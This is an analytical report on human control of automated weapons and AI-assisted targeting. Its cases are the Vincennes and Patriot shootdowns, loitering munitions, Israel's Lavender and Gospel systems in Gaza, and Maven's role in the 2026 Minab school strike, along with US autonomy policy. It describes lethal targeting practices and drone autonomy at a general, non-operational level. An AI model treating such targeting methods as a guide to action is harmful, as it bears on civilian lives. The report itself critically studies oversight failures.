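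The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, had measured the airliner's altitude correctly. The plane was climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Bode and Watts cite the Pentagon's investigation for this, but later in their study they say that the display showed a descent. The confusion seems to have arisen partly because Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change, so a question about track 4474 could have produced the Navy plane's altitude. The officer in charge of air defence could have caught the mistake by looking at the display, but did not check it.

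The Pentagon's investigators concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed". It could not distinguish one type of aircraft from another, and they considered that a matter for human judgment. They also thought that the stress of combat had probably contributed significantly to the error, which on this account was the crew's. But the Navy then spent seven years researching how people used the system, and changed the displays to remove obvious sources of error, so it evidently thought the design had contributed too.

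Another American warship nearby, the USS Sides, had no Aegis system but received the same radar data over a data link. Its captain did not fire, because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. Its specialists recognized the airliner's civilian signal at almost the same moment the Vincennes launched its missiles. This is about the closest comparison in the record of two crews facing the same decision, and it shows that a person could reach the right answer from the available data. It can't show that Aegis explains the different decisions, because the Vincennes was also under much more pressure from the gunboats.

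Bode and Watts object to the label "human error" and blame the difficulty of working with such a complex system. Their explanation is persuasive for the track numbers but less so for the unanswered warnings, which the crew took as a sign of hostility although an airliner might not answer either. The Vincennes crew disregarded correct information from the machine, so this was not a case of automation bias. The captain had the authority to hold fire, but he was working from a false report and had four minutes to discover that it was false.

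### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their batteries shot down a British Tornado jet in March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. A Patriot radar also locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery first.

The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the signal that prompts friendly aircraft to identify themselves and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. By one account, a 22-year-old lieutenant who had just finished training made the decision.

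Bode and Watts quote the British inquiry, which found several faults. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have, which made it easier for a friendly jet to fit them. The inquiry also listed the working condition of the Tornado's identification equipment, the battery's identification procedures, its orders, its operating alone, and the crew's training "to trust the Patriot system". So the system misidentified the jet first, and the crew accepted the error, as they had been trained to do.

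The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of the Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that the operators had learned to trust the software. These operators had to catch the software's mistakes, but they were among the people who knew least about its weaknesses. The board also noted that the identification system had performed badly in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had made sure the problem was fixed.

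The Army had also made its crews less able to catch the Patriot's errors. Officials claimed that the Patriot had destroyed 79 percent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel in the 1991 Gulf War. A later congressional report put the figure below 9 percent. But the Army had become confident in the automatic mode, and it reduced its crews' experience and training between the 1991 and 2003 wars. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, argues that automation called for more expertise, because the operator's remaining job is to step in when the software fails.

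The two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, a rate the Army called unacceptable. This rate leaves out the friendly aircraft that batteries tracked without firing, and the system may have classified the great majority of friendly aircraft correctly. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky and so few enemy missiles, even rare misclassifications could account for a large share of the engagements.

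After the shootdowns, new rules required Patriot crews to get permission from the Air Force before firing. The requirement applied to enemy missiles as well as friendly jets, and Hawley says it "took Patriot out of the fight" because there was too little time to ask when a ballistic missile was on its way. As with the near-certainty standard in Pakistan, higher authorities imposed the restraint.

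Since 1987, US law has allowed ballistic missile defences to use lethal fire only after an "affirmative human decision". Nobody defined the phrase, and Hawley thinks the armed forces can meet the requirement with "a warm body" at the control station.

### What the air defence study can show

Bode and Watts combined a catalogue of 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have used, with detailed accounts of five shootdowns. The catalogue collects public information on each system's automatic functions and upgrades. They could not measure human control directly, so they used two substitutes, the system's reaction time and the number of targets it can track or attack at once. The catalogue shows that software took over more tasks with successive upgrades, and the accounts of the shootdowns show which tasks remained for the crew.

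| Shootdown | Deaths | The machine's part | The crew's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 (Aegis) | 290 | Changed the track number; measured altitude correctly | Reported a climbing plane as descending |
| British and US jets, 2003 (Patriot) | 3 | Took the Tornado for a missile | Trusted the software |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 (Buk) | 298 | Mode unknown; the launcher lacked its usual radar and command support | Probably took the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport |
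| Ukraine International 752, 2020 (Tor-M1) | 176 | Mode unknown; probably had no link to the wider air picture | Took the airliner for a cruise missile, according to Iran |

Bode and Watts conclude that the operator's role has become both smaller and impossibly complex. They add that by continuing to buy and upgrade these systems, states have come to treat this small role as normal without ever debating it.

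The evidence for the first part of this claim is good for the Patriot and uneven elsewhere. In two of the five shootdowns, outsiders don't know which mode the system was in. Bode and Watts think the Iranian crew was probably working manually, because an airliner and a cruise missile fly so differently that the software was unlikely to confuse them. The crew had heard repeated warnings of incoming cruise missiles, could not reach its superiors and had about ten seconds to decide, so an operator with a much simpler weapon could have made the same mistake.

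The sources have other limits, most of which Bode and Watts acknowledge. Bode and Watts relied on makers' brochures, official fact sheets, think tank reports and the press. Makers may exaggerate what their products can do, and governments may understate it. Companies and states also use "autonomous" in different senses. The rules on which mode crews should use are mostly secret, and a system may have an automatic mode that its owners seldom switch on. A reaction time of six seconds shows how little time a crew could have, but not how much it usually has.

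Like the American inquiries, the study also starts from disasters, so it can show how supervision fails but not how often.

### Loitering munitions

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. The number of states producing them rose from fewer than 10 in 2017 to almost 24 by mid-2022, according to the analyst Daniel Gettinger. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 models and examines how armies used them in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

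Makers usually describe these weapons as having a human in the loop. The operator watches the video, approves the strike and can often call it off if civilians appear. Bode and Watts accept that most of them work this way, but dispute how much human control this guarantees. Software in many models can find, follow and select a target before the operator approves it. The operator may be a tired soldier under fire at the front, judging the software's suggestion on a small screen. Some models also seem able to attack without approval, and their owners could decide to use that ability later.

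They also found that the targets had changed. The Harpy and other early models hunted radars, which are rarely civilian. Of the 24 models in the catalogue, 14 can target people, and makers advertise 18 for use in towns and cities. The models built to attack people or armoured vehicles can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A weapon with a 50-kilometre range can reach an area of about 7,850 square kilometres, and an operator who launches it to search by itself can't know where in that area it will strike.

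The catalogue is useful evidence of what could happen, but it doesn't establish that armies have let these weapons choose their own targets. Bode and Watts write that this ability appears to be only latent in the models now in service, and that the lack of data limits what anyone can say about how well operators control them. They infer a loss of control from the weapons' design and from psychological research on automation bias, without recordings of operators at work or figures for how often operators rejected a target.

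The public record doesn't settle whether the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, attacked people on its own in Libya. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya described Kargu-2s programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator. The maker, STM, answered that an operator fully controls every mission, but Bode found that STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". She reads the panel's report as saying that the drones attacked fighters on their own in March 2020. However, the panel's wording, as Bode and Watts quote it in a summary of their own report, describes how the drones were set up, which is weaker evidence than a confirmed attack. STM's two descriptions can't both be complete, and neither shows what happened in Libya.

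### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

Radio jamming has given armies in Ukraine a reason to automate that has little to do with speed. A pilot who steers a small attack drone by video can lose the signal near the end of the flight, when the drone drops towards the ground or nears a jammer. Final-stage autonomy is meant to solve this. The operator marks a target on the screen, and software tracks its shape in the camera image and steers the drone into the target without a radio link.

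A person still chooses the target in this arrangement, so the drone would count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. But the operator gives up the chance to call off the attack. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link 500 metres from the target, the operator cannot stop it for the last 18 seconds. This matters little for a tank in an open field, but much more for a car on a village street, where a passer-by can walk into the blast area in less time.

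But if the link fails before anyone has marked a target and the software then looks for one, the drone would be an autonomous weapon by almost any definition. From outside, this can look identical to a case where someone marked the target before the link failed, because in both the video cuts out and the drone hits something. The wreckage doesn't show which happened either, as Heller found with the Lancet and the Punisher.

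Most statements about such attacks come from people with an interest in them. In October 2022 a Ukrainian officer, Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar, said that Ukraine "already conducts fully robotic operations, without human intervention". Bode and Watts quote this statement, but it doesn't make clear whether the machines chose what to attack. They found references to AI in targeting for only two of the 24 models they studied, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. Other makers promise that their drones can find their way without satellite navigation, which doesn't establish who picks the target.

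The use of loitering munitions in Ukraine is well documented, and many models are known to have software that can follow a target. It is much less certain how often a drone has completed an attack after losing contact with its operator, and even less certain whether any has chosen a target unaided. Bode and Watts's account of the war stops in early 2023, when this technology was much less developed than in 2026. In May 2025 Bode still considered it uncertain whether, and how, loitering munitions operate without human control. Neither army has much reason to disclose the details, since an enemy could use them to defeat the software. A report that a drone "attacked by itself" therefore means little unless we know whether a person had already marked the target.

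### Fast threats and the cost of delay

Many people who worry about autonomous weapons are fairly comfortable with air defence. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organization PAX, gives some of the reasons. The user knows roughly where the force will be applied, and is on the spot to see when the situation changes and switch the system off. The targets are simple, mostly missiles and shells in the sky, so the user can understand what will trigger the weapon. On this view, a good decision about where and when to switch the system on can make up for a weak veto later. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues more generally that people can use such systems as extensions of their own will and stay responsible for the results.

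Requiring a person to decide before a weapon fires can also lead to deaths. In May 1987, fourteen months before the Vincennes fired, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the same waters, killing 37 sailors. The Stark's crew had watched the jet for an hour, and its captain had decided not to engage. The US then gave its captains more freedom to fire first. The Vincennes was operating under those looser rules when it fired, and they contributed to the 290 deaths that followed.

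Automatic fire has an advantage against a missile already in flight because a crew has little time to confirm the target. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres, about the maximum range of a close-in gun or missile system, in 50 seconds. One flying three times as fast takes about 17 seconds. A crew that spends ten seconds confirming each target uses a fifth of the available time in the first case and more than half in the second. If several missiles arrive together, the crew may not have time to confirm them all.

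This is a strong argument for automatic fire against missiles, and Bode and Watts don't really answer it. But it depends on what is in the sky. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic Patriot. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot operated with the same settings when there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The targets were no longer simple, so the conditions that make air defence seem safe no longer held, and nobody had changed the settings to match.

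The exception is even harder to justify for loitering munitions. They travel many kilometres from their users, and many of them can attack people, who are far harder to classify than a shell in flight. A weapon that can circle for hours seldom has to strike quickly either, so the main argument for letting it finish an attack alone is that jamming can cut its link to the operator. Jamming is a real military problem, but it justifies this autonomy only when an operator has already chosen the target. Bode and Watts go further and want states to keep a person assessing each strike in real time, limit how long and how far these weapons may search, and forbid any that select people as targets by themselves.

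## Wartime evidence on AI-assisted targeting

An air force can run out of targets before it runs out of bombs, because analysts have to find each target, check the evidence and keep track of it. Ekelhof found that such intelligence work makes up most of the targeting process. This work slows a campaign even when nobody intends it as a safeguard. AI-assisted targeting, in which software finds, ranks or proposes targets for people to approve, removes much of it. The public evidence on the effects comes mainly from Israel's war in Gaza and the American war with Iran in 2026, and much of it relies on anonymous sources.

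### Labour as a limit on pace

In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly set out to kill only senior commanders in their homes, because such attacks often killed the whole family and would have been disproportionate for anyone less important. *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, reports that each attack also took a lot of preparation. An officer had to cross-check evidence that a man was a senior member of Hamas's armed wing, find his address and phone number, and establish when he was home. Staff could do this by hand for a few dozen men. In 2021 an Israeli intelligence commander, writing under a pen name, complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

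Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine for *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) that the Israeli air force, attacking 100 to 200 targets a day, had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. The army created a targets division in 2019, with hundreds of soldiers and AI software, to find targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Israel had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

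Kochavi's comparison probably exaggerates the change. At 50 a year, Israel would have needed more than a century to find the targets it hit in 2014, so it must have had faster methods in wartime. The numbers of targets attacked, which +972 Magazine collected, show a smaller increase:

| Campaign in Gaza | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
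| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The daily rate in 2023 was two to four times that of the earlier wars. The army also sustained that rate for five weeks without running out of targets. The officers' account of 2014 and 2021 suggests it could not have done so before.

Software alone doesn't explain the number of targets, because the Israeli army also widened the range of things it attacked. By its own count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were "power targets", mostly high-rises and public buildings. Officers said that the army destroys these to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. One former official said that every building in Gaza has something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target can do so. By that reasoning, the army could find plenty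 of targets even without AI.

### How the Gospel and Lavender are said to work

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings as targets. In November 2023, the Israeli military confirmed that it used the system, in a statement about "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". According to +972 Magazine's sources, the system processes more data than tens of thousands of officers could, and the sites it recommends include the homes of suspected militants. The target file includes an estimate of how many civilians an attack on a home would kill. A person looks at the targets before each attack but, as one former officer put it, "need not spend a lot of time on them".

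Lavender rates how likely people are to be militants. The officers who described it to +972 Magazine said that the army gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned which features these men had in common, looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. The intelligence commander's book lists features that a system of this kind might use, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. The book doesn't name Lavender, so the features Lavender uses may differ.

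People decide how high a score has to be before someone becomes a target. Lowering that threshold adds the people whose identification is least certain. A separate program called Where's Daddy? tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's home. Officers did not always check again that the man was there before the bombing, and on several occasions he had already left.

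### What six officers described

On 7 October 2023 Hamas led an attack on southern Israel that killed around 1,200 people. The Israeli army then decided that any member of Hamas's armed wing, whatever his rank, could be targeted and killed at home. This expanded the target list from dozens of people to tens of thousands. The officers said the army turned to Lavender because no staff could check so many people by hand.

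+972 Magazine based its account on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these systems. They said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found about 90 percent correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man, since neither group has women in its armed wing.

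The best-known details do not all have the same support:

| Claim | Who made it | The military's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four officers | No such kill list exists |
| About 10 percent of the names were wrong | Officers citing the army's own sample check | It uses no AI that predicts whether someone is a terrorist |
| Approving a target took about 20 seconds | One senior officer, about his own work | An analyst must examine every target independently |
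| A strike on a junior militant could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians | Two officers, one for each number | It weighs the expected civilian harm of each attack individually |

If the officer who mentioned 20 seconds per name was typical, checking had almost stopped limiting the pace of targeting. At that speed, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour days. At an hour per name, ten people working the same days would need about a year.

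The same officer also said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Confirming that the person on the phone was male could not reveal these mistakes, so the reviewer's catch rate for them in the filter model was zero. The officer said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The 10 percent error rate may be too low because it depended on whom the checkers counted as Hamas, though their sample of several hundred was large enough. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers, which would make the software more likely to pick out people like them. Officers also attacked people with lower scores on days when few scored high enough. A looser definition of a Hamas operative included police officers and civil defence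 staff.

The length of the list is another reason to doubt the 90 percent figure. If 90 percent of the 37,000 names were correct, Lavender had found 33,300 militants, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members. Islamic Jihad's fighters could make up the difference, but only if the software had found nearly everyone in both groups. More likely, the army measured the 90 percent on a shorter list, and accuracy was worse when the list was longest.

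Some of the officers defended the system. The senior officer trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that the machine "did it coldly". This resembles Arkin's argument that machines without anger could behave better than soldiers. Another officer thought it reasonable to spend an analyst's time on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, and to accept the resulting mistakes.

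Human discretion sometimes increased the number of targets. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. He said that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and that nobody senior had made it. People in his position had authority over the list, but all the pressure on them was to lengthen it. The senior officer said that superiors shouted at the staff to bring them more targets.

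### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that IDF directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. It later said it was "completely false" that the Gospel and Lavender autonomously select targets, or that the military uses them to strike targets unlawfully.

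Much of this denial is compatible with what the officers described. They said that human approval had become a formality, not that Lavender attacked anyone without it. A directive can require an independent examination while staff under pressure spend only a few seconds on it, or while their superiors count those few seconds as an examination. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also finds the two accounts at least partly consistent, and says the real disagreement is over what people did after the software's initial screening.

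The claim that Israel has no system for predicting who is a militant is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold, and that the army had used the software in May 2021. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides of the lecture, and Israeli media had reported on it before the war. The lecture is the best corroboration of how such a system works because it comes from the military. But the speaker also said that people made the final decisions, and the lecture can't show how carefully they did so after October 2023.

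Later coverage relies partly on earlier reporting, so it is not fully independent evidence. The Guardian published its own story, but +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper, according to Fortune (2024). Human Rights Watch (2024) based its guide to the Israeli tools partly on media reports, although it also used interviews and material that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake.

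The officers also disagree about timing. The army reportedly approved the sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, which would mean it was ending just as the approval came. Another said the army didn't extend its tracking to everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. These accounts can't all be right, and the number of people who died because Lavender marked them depends heavily on which one is.

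### Mistakes and permitted deaths

+972 Magazine attributes thousands of deaths to the AI program's decisions, an inference that gives the software too much of the responsibility. Even a target list without mistakes would have led to very many civilian deaths, because the army chose to bomb junior militants at home with their families and set a high limit on how many others could die.

Suppose the army bombs 100 homes, each containing a man on the list and ten civilians, as in one officer's example. If 10 percent of the men are not militants, the bombs kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians, 110 of them in the ten homes chosen by mistake. A reviewer who caught every mistake would stop those ten attacks and save 110 civilians, but the other 900 would still die. A rule that no strike may kill more than five civilians would stop all 100 attacks.

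Something like this seems to have happened briefly. The senior officer said that after the first week the limit fell from 15 civilians to five, which "made it really difficult for us to attack" when a whole family was at home. The army then raised it again. His account is one of the clearest descriptions of a restraint that worked during the war, and that restraint was a numerical limit set by his superiors. The officers gave three reasons why the mass bombing of junior militants ended. The United States pressed Israel to stop, the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, and the software that linked people to houses worked less well once most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed and almost everyone had fled. Their account does not mention reviewers rejecting targets.

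The software still mattered, because the policy needed tens of thousands of names and addresses that analysts could not have compiled by hand in time. An army without such software could have adopted the same policy, but it would have carried it out much more slowly or bombed without naming anyone.

### Maven in the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war with Iran, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, and more than twice Israel's daily average in the first five weeks in Gaza. In November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth claimed a total of more than 13,000 targets, according to Radar Online's *Pete Hegseth Claims Trump 'Kicked Their Teeth In' With 'Historic Military Victory'* (2026). Planners had drawn up the target list beforehand, so the first-day rate doesn't show how long anyone spent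 on each target.

The fullest account of that planning is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. US Central Command planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff choose targets and coordinate attacks. Officials told Bloomberg that in earlier conflicts staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and judge how well each one served the operation's aims, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes before the attack on Iran. Their comparison doesn't cover how long a commander or lawyer took to approve a target.

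Commercial AI models also played some part in the war, but little public information is available about what they did. A June 2026 Bloomberg article, republished by NDTV, reports that Anthropic supplied AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, "including for use in Iran operations", but doesn't specify the task. That description could cover either summarizing documents or proposing targets, which would raise different concerns.

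The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. No public evidence from Iran contradicts this. Analysts, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally all had a role in the targeting process. But the statement is about who made the decision, so it would still be true if people had approved a target based on old information.

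### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children. An earlier Bloomberg article estimated that 120 children were killed. The investigative outlet Drop Site News interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers and counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian officials had claimed 168 to 180 deaths, and Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted a journalist who doubted their figures. The later counts are lower than Iran's but confirm that the strike killed more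 than 100 children.

Responsibility became clear slowly, as it had after the Kabul strike. Officials involved in the internal investigation said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. Within days, two officials told Reuters that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). President Trump nevertheless suggested that Iran had done it, and as late as July he said nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

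The underlying mistake was that American records still listed the school as a military facility. Its land had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but commercial satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off and had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings, and the school also had a website.

Everything known about why nobody corrected the records comes from unnamed officials. They told Bloomberg that the strike followed from a series of smaller failures:

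- An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.
- The administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack shortened the time for finalizing targets.
- Some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.
- Hegseth had cut the teams that work to reduce civilian harm by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site.

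The officials name AI as a factor, but they describe the problem as the staff's misplaced trust in it. None of them is reported to have said that the software misread an image or chose the school by itself. People had classified the site years earlier and failed to update the entry. Staff then put it into Maven with other potential targets, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the officials are right, this was automation bias, specifically an error of omission. Nobody could explain to Bloomberg why the staff expected Maven to warn them.

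It is hard to know whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Staff compiling the list by hand from the same database would have found the same wrong entry. With hours for the work, they would have been more likely to open a recent image, but nobody had corrected the entry in the quieter years before the war. The officials were unsure whether the civilian harm team would have caught the mistake. One remaining team member could not have checked the whole list, because 1,000 targets at ten minutes each would take 167 hours.

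The weapon also left little chance to correct the strike after launch. A Tomahawk cruise missile usually flies to coordinates loaded before launch, so its launch crew does not watch the target and cannot react to what appears there the way the helicopter pilots did in Uruzgan. Accounts differ on how much time, if any, there was to stop the second missile at Minab. Fox News put the two strikes about 40 minutes apart in a photo caption, while a teacher told Drop Site that the second explosion followed quickly.

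In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on the same day, which killed 22 people in the city of Lamerd, were war crimes. The attacker has a duty to verify a target whatever tools its staff use, so the mission's conclusion doesn't depend on what Maven did.

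The Pentagon's own findings could settle more of this. Central Command opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside the command. CNN later reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, officials were planning in October to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, although people involved had described it as nearly complete for months. Members of both houses of Congress are trying to force its release through draft defence bills. Until then, the claim that reliance on AI contributed to the deaths rests on Bloomberg's sources, since newspapers that repeat it cite Bloomberg's investigation.

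### Whether automatic checks could prevent such strikes

Several targeting experts draw the opposite lesson from Minab and want more automation. They told Bloomberg that software could compare every proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag signs that should disqualify it. A person familiar with this work said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many they caught or missed.

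The argument is strong for a case like Minab, where the evidence was public, almost a decade old and easy to recognize. A computer can compare thousands of entries with recent maps in the time an analyst needs to check a few. It could also direct analysts to the targets most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and that an automatic check flags 8 of them along with 5 percent of the correct ones. At an hour per target, analysts would need about 58 hours to examine the flagged targets, instead of 1,000 hours to examine every target, and could still stop most of the mistakes.

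Opinio Juris similarly argues that Lavender and the Gospel could have been a useful starting point in Gaza, like a specialized search engine, if there had been enough analysts to investigate each person or building they proposed. On this view, the harm comes when an army uses the time the software saves to attack more targets instead of checking them.

Such checks would be less useful against the mistakes that the Israeli officers described. A school stays in one place and appears on maps, but no public source shows that a militant has lent his phone to his brother. Automatic checks also apply whatever definition of a target the government has chosen, so they would have approved a strike on a correctly identified junior militant at home with ten relatives.

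They could also lead staff to look less carefully at targets the software does not flag. In the example, two wrong targets get through without a warning. Staff might still examine a sample of the unflagged targets if they know that the check misses a fifth of errors, but they would not if they believe it catches everything. According to the officials, people at Minab were already relying on a warning that nobody had promised Maven would give.

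## What official assurances of human control promise

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" but did not specify which decisions are critical. The phrase surely covers a commander's approval of a target, but it may not cover an analyst's check that a building on the list is still a military site, the step that failed at Minab.

An official assurance of human control can be true and still promise little. Its value depends on which decision a person has to make, whether that person must have the information, time and power to refuse, and whether anyone checks that the assurance is kept. Even an assurance that is strict on all of these points may not limit how often a government uses force.

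### The American directive

The most detailed American assurance is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not specify any decision that a person must make in every attack, so a commander may exercise all the judgment it requires by deciding when and where to launch an autonomous weapon.

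In 2018 the US government defended "appropriate" as a flexible term, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. A gun that protects a ship from missiles does need a different rule from a drone that searches a town for people, but the department could have set a minimum for each kind of weapon, and it set none. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify ambiguities in the 2012 text. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group, noted that the new version again left the phrase unexplained.

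The rest of the directive is more specific. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment. If the software later changes how the weapon behaves, testers may have to examine the weapon again.

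The rule about breaking off is the closest the directive comes to having a person notice that something has changed. It works only for limits that somebody thought to set and that the weapon can detect. A drone can detect that it has left a ten-kilometre area or flown for longer than two hours, but it may not be able to detect that the soldiers in a house have gone and a family has moved in.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces may use them. The officials must confirm that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. A weapon that fails this review should never reach an operator. But the review covers only the type of weapon, and the officials do not review the attacks that commanders later carry out with approved weapons.

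Weapons that don't need this review include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend ships, bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as these systems fire only at objects, not people. The directive doesn't apply to mines or to systems that are not weapons. Planning software such as Maven probably doesn't count as a weapon, so the main American policy on autonomy probably doesn't cover the software that has done most to speed up targeting. The policy also binds only the Department of Defense. As the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out, it does not apply to the CIA, which carried out much of the drone campaign in Pakistan.

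The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress now requires the department to report any waiver, and to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These reports could show how often officials make exceptions, but the reports go to the congressional defense committees, and the public may not see them.

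Directive 3000.09 requires clear displays and a way to switch functions off, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't protect an operator who refuses. Unlike the near-certainty standard of 2013, the directive doesn't limit how often commanders may use a weapon, or against whom, beyond what the laws of war and their other orders already require. An army could follow it fully and still carry out ten times as many attacks as the year before.

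### A new doctrine and a missed deadline

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the unpublished version, and NDTV carried their account. The doctrine says that in current systems "a human initiates actions". A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that fast-moving wars and rivals' use of AI may eventually require completely autonomous systems.

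This would move the person from in the loop to on the loop, so an operator's hesitation would no longer prevent an attack. The chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorize any particular weapon, but it is hard to reconcile with the assurance that a human is *always* in the loop, unless officials count monitoring as being in the loop or are talking only about the present.

The doctrine also warns the armed forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for obeying the laws of war whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide them. The Joint Staff, which advises the military's most senior officer, described a greater focus on reducing civilian harm as one of the doctrine's main changes.

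The doctrine's treatment of speed suggests less restraint. According to the doctrine, AI will shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it, and "increase the tempo of operations". AI could also improve the evidence by comparing data from several sources before an attack. Whether attacks become more careful or only faster depends on whether commanders use the time saved for checking. People outside the government cannot easily find out what the doctrine now requires of commanders, because the latest public version dates from 2018.

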